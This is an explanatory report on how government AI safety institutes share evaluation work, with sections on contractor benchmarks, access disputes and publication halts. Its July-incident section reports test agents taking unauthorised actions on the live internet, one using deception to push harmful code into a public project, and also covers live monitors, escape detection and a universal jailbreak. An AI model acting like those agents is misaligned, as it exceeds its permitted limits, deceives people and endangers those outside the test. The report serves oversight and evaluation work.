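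One Intercode prompt told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was really named "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used the shared prompt would have had the same problem, and their matching scores might have made the result look more reliable. In another task, agents failed every time, apparently because they couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. An institute with a different network setup might have got a different score, and the disagreement would have exposed the fault.

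This is the main drawback of sharing tools, but sharing them saves a lot of time. The three members that ran the hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench, even though the United States wasn't taking part. They also used UK AISI's statistical software, and UK AISI suggested code to make the models work with Inspect. Each member would have needed much longer to write all of this itself than to check the shared version for faults.

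### Borrowing specialists from other agencies

The American centre also shares work with other US government agencies. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which began in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

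The members contribute expertise, equipment and other resources. They develop tests, assess risks and red-team models together, on subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. This gives a centre with perhaps a few dozen staff access to specialists it could hardly hire itself. For example, a weapons scientist at a national laboratory can judge whether a model's answer is right, so the centre doesn't need to employ one all year for the few weeks when it has a suitable model to test.

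Several taskforce members do more than advise. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) described the taskforce as an opportunity for safety experts to test models before deployment. According to NIST, evaluators from across government also give regular feedback through it.

The centre's 2026 agreements with developers allow some of this work to be classified. Its job is to lead unclassified evaluations, but it coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, whose specialists can use secret knowledge to write questions and mark the answers. The centre probably can't share classified results with UK AISI as freely as unclassified ones, so closer cooperation with other US agencies could make it harder to work with the UK.

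NIST's announcement lists the agencies but not how many hours their specialists will provide, so it is hard to estimate how much TRAINS adds to throughput. The specialists also have other jobs and may be busy when a model arrives at short notice.

A long list of partners can overstate how much work is shared. NIST also has a consortium of about 280 outside organisations, which it relaunched in May 2026 with six working groups, including ones on testing and on chemical and biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had published no record of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements since 2024.

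### Tests built by contractors

An institute can also get a company to help write its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. The set came from a research agreement that Scale AI and the American centre announced in February 2025.

DualChem asks ambiguous questions about chemical procedures that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas most earlier chemistry tests contained openly harmful requests. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate; the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Contrary to the researchers'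 expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get. DualChem can only partly measure that, and a full answer would still need an uplift study.

The government still saves a lot of effort, because Scale organised much of the slow expert work in advance. The centre can now use the questions, which Scale keeps private, to test each new model.

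Scale may have a conflict of interest because it builds testing infrastructure for private companies as well as governments. A contractor that wants business from AI developers may be reluctant to design a test on which their models do badly. A contractor also has a reason to find gaps that further tests could fill. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cares about.

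These incentives don't show that DualChem is biased, and the agreement limits Scale's influence in some ways. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Fenkell said officials must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. But officials who rely on a contractor's questions and marking could interpret faulty results without knowing they are faulty.

The centre could check the work with fairly little effort. Its own chemists could re-mark a random sample of 60 answers. If they found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 5 per cent. They could also write some questions that Scale never sees. If a model did much better on Scale's questions than on equally difficult government ones, the centre would have good reason to investigate.

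### Should smaller institutes specialise?

A small institute could avoid much duplication by concentrating on what it knows best, such as a local language, an important national industry or one kind of safeguard. Building cyber ranges like UK AISI's would take years and might add little to what UK AISI already knows. But the small institute's staff may be far better than UK AISI's at judging whether a chatbot's answer in their own language is dangerous.

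The joint exercises support this argument in the case of languages. In the agent tests, automated markers disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Local knowledge of the law also revealed a problem that a larger institute with more computing power could have missed. Canadian testers pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's poetry didn't test copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

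A country can specialise without a large permanent staff. Australia took part in the language exercise a year before its institute opened in 2026. It used researchers from Data61, a group at the national science agency CSIRO, according to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The main objection is that a government may need evidence it has checked itself. Adan and colleagues argue that to be independent, an institute must be able to run a test, repeat it and continue testing over time, not only contribute to it. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring methods. If the Kenyan government doubted a result, its institute might be unable to rerun the test.

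Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African projects. Where African researchers designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access it needed, they never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from how they define independence. Lack of money doesn't fully explain the pattern in the joint exercises, though, since there is no record of Canada running the models either. Canada may have preferred to work on languages.

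Governments also have different interests. CAISSI's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a country considering regulating American technologies could reasonably hesitate to rely on CAISSI's tests alone. Britain's trouble getting access to American models in September 2026 showed that cooperation can become unreliable when a government needs it.

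Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. An institute could then specialise in that part and repeat a sample of its partners' work. In the earlier example, each institute cut its workload from 24 person-weeks to 14 by taking half the subjects. Repeating a tenth of its partner's tests, which would require its own access to the model, would add about 1.2 person-weeks, so the institute would still save more than a third of its time.

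## When access, security or publication stops the work

Between June and November 2026, government testers ran into problems that more staff would not have solved. UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months after AI agents acted against real people during one of them. In September it did not get early access to several American models. The American centre kept testing, but White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

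### The July incident

UK AISI had built a new cyber range and wanted to compare it with an existing one, so it ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking requests.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code approved for a public software project, but a maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

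The agents used an internet connection that the institute had given them for downloading tools. They did not break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's own systems.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol's occurred in 1 of its 35. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so these aren't ordinary failure rates. The software can reset the simulated network before each run, but not the public internet.

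The test was partly at fault, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. But some agents went beyond them even with the right instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the institute's technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. CAISI's researchers had recommended clear rules in prompts the year before. The institute couldn't establish whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

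On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on Saturday 25 July. Automated tests save so much staff time largely because they can run unattended over a weekend, and the institute had no monitoring designed to follow these runs as they happened.

### Two months without the riskiest tests

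After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work that week, about nine weeks after it had stopped the July runs. It called the changes so far a first phase, so some restrictions probably remained.

Some testing of new models continued during the pause. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations let testers study the kind of behaviour they saw in July without exposing anyone to it. It is unclear whether Astra also went through any of the paused tests.

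The incident also took some staff away from testing new models or writing new tasks. Several of the institute's teams worked on the new security measures, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Staff also had to review all 122 runs, contact the people affected, start an audit of past tests and arrange an independent review by METR. In late October the institute published a further investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

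Even an institute with no security failures of its own would have lost some testing time that summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems, and blamed a fault in a third party's test environment. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and resumed them on 31 August.

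### What the safeguards add to each run

UK AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests, and it had made them by October. The changes add some work once per test and some on every run.

| Change | Work before the runs | Work during the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter internet controls | Decide which sites and actions the agent needs, and justify any access | Look into failures caused by blocked connections |
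| Live monitoring | Build the monitor and check its accuracy | Respond to alerts |
| Redesigned tests | Confirm that the intended solution works, and limit what a disobedient agent could reach | Very little |

The internet controls have to allow some online actions and block others. For example, they might let an agent download a programming tool from a website but stop it from posting anything there. The institute already used similarly detailed controls in its other tests, but it has to adapt them to each cyber range, and an agent may fail simply because a control blocks something it legitimately needs.

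Live monitoring is harder to staff. UK AISI doesn't estimate how much time it takes, but for illustration, if each of the 122 runs had lasted 24 hours, having one person watch each run continuously would have taken 2,928 hours of staff time, or about 78 working weeks. If software had watched the runs instead and raised two alerts per run, each taking 15 minutes to check, the total would have fallen to 61 hours, or less than two working weeks. A small team could manage the second workload but not the first.

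Somebody would still have to be available at night and at weekends, unless the software could stop a run itself. If Anthropic's new monitor detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. UK AISI wanted its own monitoring to have the ability to flag or block actions as they happen.

Automatic stopping can damage the results, though. A monitor for a hacking test has to distinguish the attack the agent is supposed to make from one it isn't, and it will sometimes be wrong. If an agent issues 1,000 permitted commands in a run and the monitor wrongly stops one in 10,000, about 10 per cent of runs will end early by mistake. If it wrongly stops one in 1,000, about 63 per cent will. An institute that makes only ten attempts on a cyber range has few runs to spare, and may not have time to repeat a day-long run before its findings are due.

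The redesigned tests mostly add work at the start. Before using a range, staff can check that the intended solution works, perhaps with a script that carries it out. They can rerun the script whenever somebody changes the range. Since a misconfigured prompt contributed to the July incident, these checks would be worth doing for the accuracy of the scores alone.

The changes also make new scores harder to compare with old ones. A new model might score lower than its predecessor only because the predecessor could search the internet freely and the new one can't. To correct for this, the institute would have to rerun earlier models under the new rules. Testing seven models with ten attempts each on two ranges would take 140 runs, more than the July exercise took.

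Developers now also set conditions for testing. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that Anthropic requires outside organisations testing models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep them in isolated systems, without internet access by default. Testers must check that these systems are secure before testing begins and monitor the models throughout. An institute can do much of the checking before it gets a model, but if a check fails on the first morning of a three-day window, fixing the problem will use up testing time.

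### Which models Britain had in September

In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The New York Times. By late September, newspapers were reporting that the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from the institute. The evidence for this is much better for some models than for others.

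| Model | UK AISI's access | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | The institute's director, in a letter |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | The institute's director, in the same letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld | Unnamed sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing under way by 12 October | The AI minister, in public |

The claim about Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models comes from a Politico report of 24 September. According to ITPro, Politico's sources said the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. US officials wanted to examine the models themselves before the companies shared them with other countries. A senior US official, also unnamed, defended this as American policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company replied when ITPro asked for confirmation. The Indian Express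 notes that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

The official's statement seems to conflict with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. US agencies may have finished with Astra in time for Britain to test it before release, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official claimed. Either way, a rule that US agencies test first can deny Britain access before release if their review lasts until launch day.

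Mythos 5.1 is a separate case because nobody has publicly established that the White House kept the institute from testing it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The company's pause on outside cyber tests ended only the day before it released the model, which might explain a lack of cyber testing, but not why the institute got no access for other tests, such as those on biology or sabotage.

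Even if Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1, UK AISI's own security pause would have kept it from running its highest-risk cyber tests before the launch. A full set of results would have required both access to the model and an end to the pause.

Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models launched on 22 September, so the institute could presumably have used the public versions. But it lost the chance to report problems before launch, and possibly access to versions with reduced safeguards.

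### How long the loss lasted

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days. This matches the time between Politico's report on 24 September and The Telegraph's report on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind, so it may not be how long the companies withheld anything. Counting to the minister's announcement on 12 October instead gives 20 days from the launch of Opus 5.5, or 41 days from the release of Mythos 5.1.

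Narayan, the AI minister, named only Gemini 4 Argon when he announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He didn't say whether the institute now had access to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine said the institute had "resumed" frontier testing, but this may overstate the interruption, since the institute had published its work on Astra two weeks earlier.

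The US government had security reasons for wanting to go first. Mythos-class models can carry out serious cyber-attacks, and an early version may have weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed. Bloomberg also reports that the administration had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so the request to withhold models from Britain fits a wider policy.

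But if the US government keeps British testers out, it also loses the benefit of their findings. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that OpenAI then tried to fix, and those fixes protect American users too. It might be better to let both institutes test at the same time and limit who sees the results.

According to The Telegraph, Narayan lobbied for the reversal. In his speech, he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. Diplomacy worked, which is encouraging, but an institute can't easily plan its year around access that depends on diplomacy.

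Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can't take early access for granted, and want it to do more work that doesn't depend on early access. For example, UK AISI could develop Inspect into the tool that the whole industry uses and help private testing companies meet common standards. This work would be useful, but it wouldn't reveal what is wrong with a particular model before its launch.

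### The halt to American reports

In June, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reported that American officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Trump's new executive order. The Journal's unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

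Some assessments came out anyway, so the later claim that the centre had "stopped publishing" seems confusing until the events are put in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order on early access |
| The following week | The Wall Street Journal reports the instruction to stop publishing |
| 23 July | UK AISI publishes its joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3 |
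| August | Congress begins asking why the centre's reports have stopped |
| By 31 August | The administration completes the details of its voluntary cyber tests |
| 28 October | Scale AI publishes DualChem, the chemistry test it developed with the centre |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |

The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 seems to have appeared after the instruction too, since Z.ai released that model only in June. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are both open-weight models from Chinese companies, so the exceptions would make sense if officials mainly wanted to stop reports on American models. Officials might also have approved publications case by case. DualChem is a weaker exception because Scale published it, and it is a new test with Scale's own results rather than the centre's assessment of a particular model.

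The June instruction seemed temporary because it was tied to carrying out the executive order. The administration had settled the details of the voluntary tests by the end of August, but the reports had not resumed by November. The continued silence is therefore harder to explain as a short delay, though it doesn't prove that officials broke a promise, because the order also involved other work.

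### Leadership and reporting lines

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the November story from the Associated Press, reports that the centre had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of starting in April. Transformer identifies him as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then became acting director while still running NIST.

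Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By that account, the centre remains part of the Commerce Department but also answers to the White House. This is a looser arrangement than the one CNA had reported in October, in which officials from the centre were to move to the White House. The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

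Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to rule out, because Congress may not know who has read a draft or asked for changes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants independent experts to make policy "in a way that best serves the American public".

Supporters of the change argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Their point about influence is reasonable. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted access to it, but its findings had little effect on the decision. Independent reports are also of little use if nobody in power reads them. But the centre could brief the White House on every result and still publish its findings under its own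 name.

### The case for secrecy

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted national security to carry more weight in model testing. A hostile government could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking skills which model is worth stealing, and some of the centre's work draws on classified knowledge. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that test questions also have to stay private.

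These are good reasons to withhold questions, attack methods and some findings, but not everything. The institutes faced the same problem in 2024, when UK AISI left its biology results out of the joint reports on Sonnet and o1 and published most of the rest.

Speed is a weaker argument for secrecy. David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that excessive testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. He was objecting to the testing itself, and results can be published after a release without delaying it. The joint reports of 2024, for instance, came out after the models had launched.

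Not all the developers were pressing for a weaker centre. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve the centre's power and give it more resources, even though the centre tests its models. A company may prefer an expert tester it knows to security officials with less experience and more power to delay a launch.

Publication also lets outsiders find errors, such as the conflicting scores in the 2024 report on o1. If an unpublished report contains a similar mistake, the officials who rely on it may never notice.

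### Missing tests and missing reports

The public loses evidence both when UK AISI never runs a test and when CAISI runs one but doesn't publish it. The risk from the model is probably greater in the first case, because nobody learns what the test would have found. In the second, the government may still act on the result and the developer may still fix a weakness.

Unpublished work still counts towards throughput. An institute might test slightly more models if it didn't have to prepare its reports for the public. In June, Transformer's sources said that testing at the American centre was continuing much as before, but an outsider who measured throughput by counting reports would have concluded that the centre had almost stopped work.

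The same mistake is possible with UK AISI. If it publishes nothing about a model, it may have had no access, run no tests because of a security pause, or completed tests that it chose not to discuss. The institutes could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing quarterly totals, such as the number of models they received before release, the number they tested and the number of tests they had to postpone. They could do this without naming any models or revealing their weaknesses.
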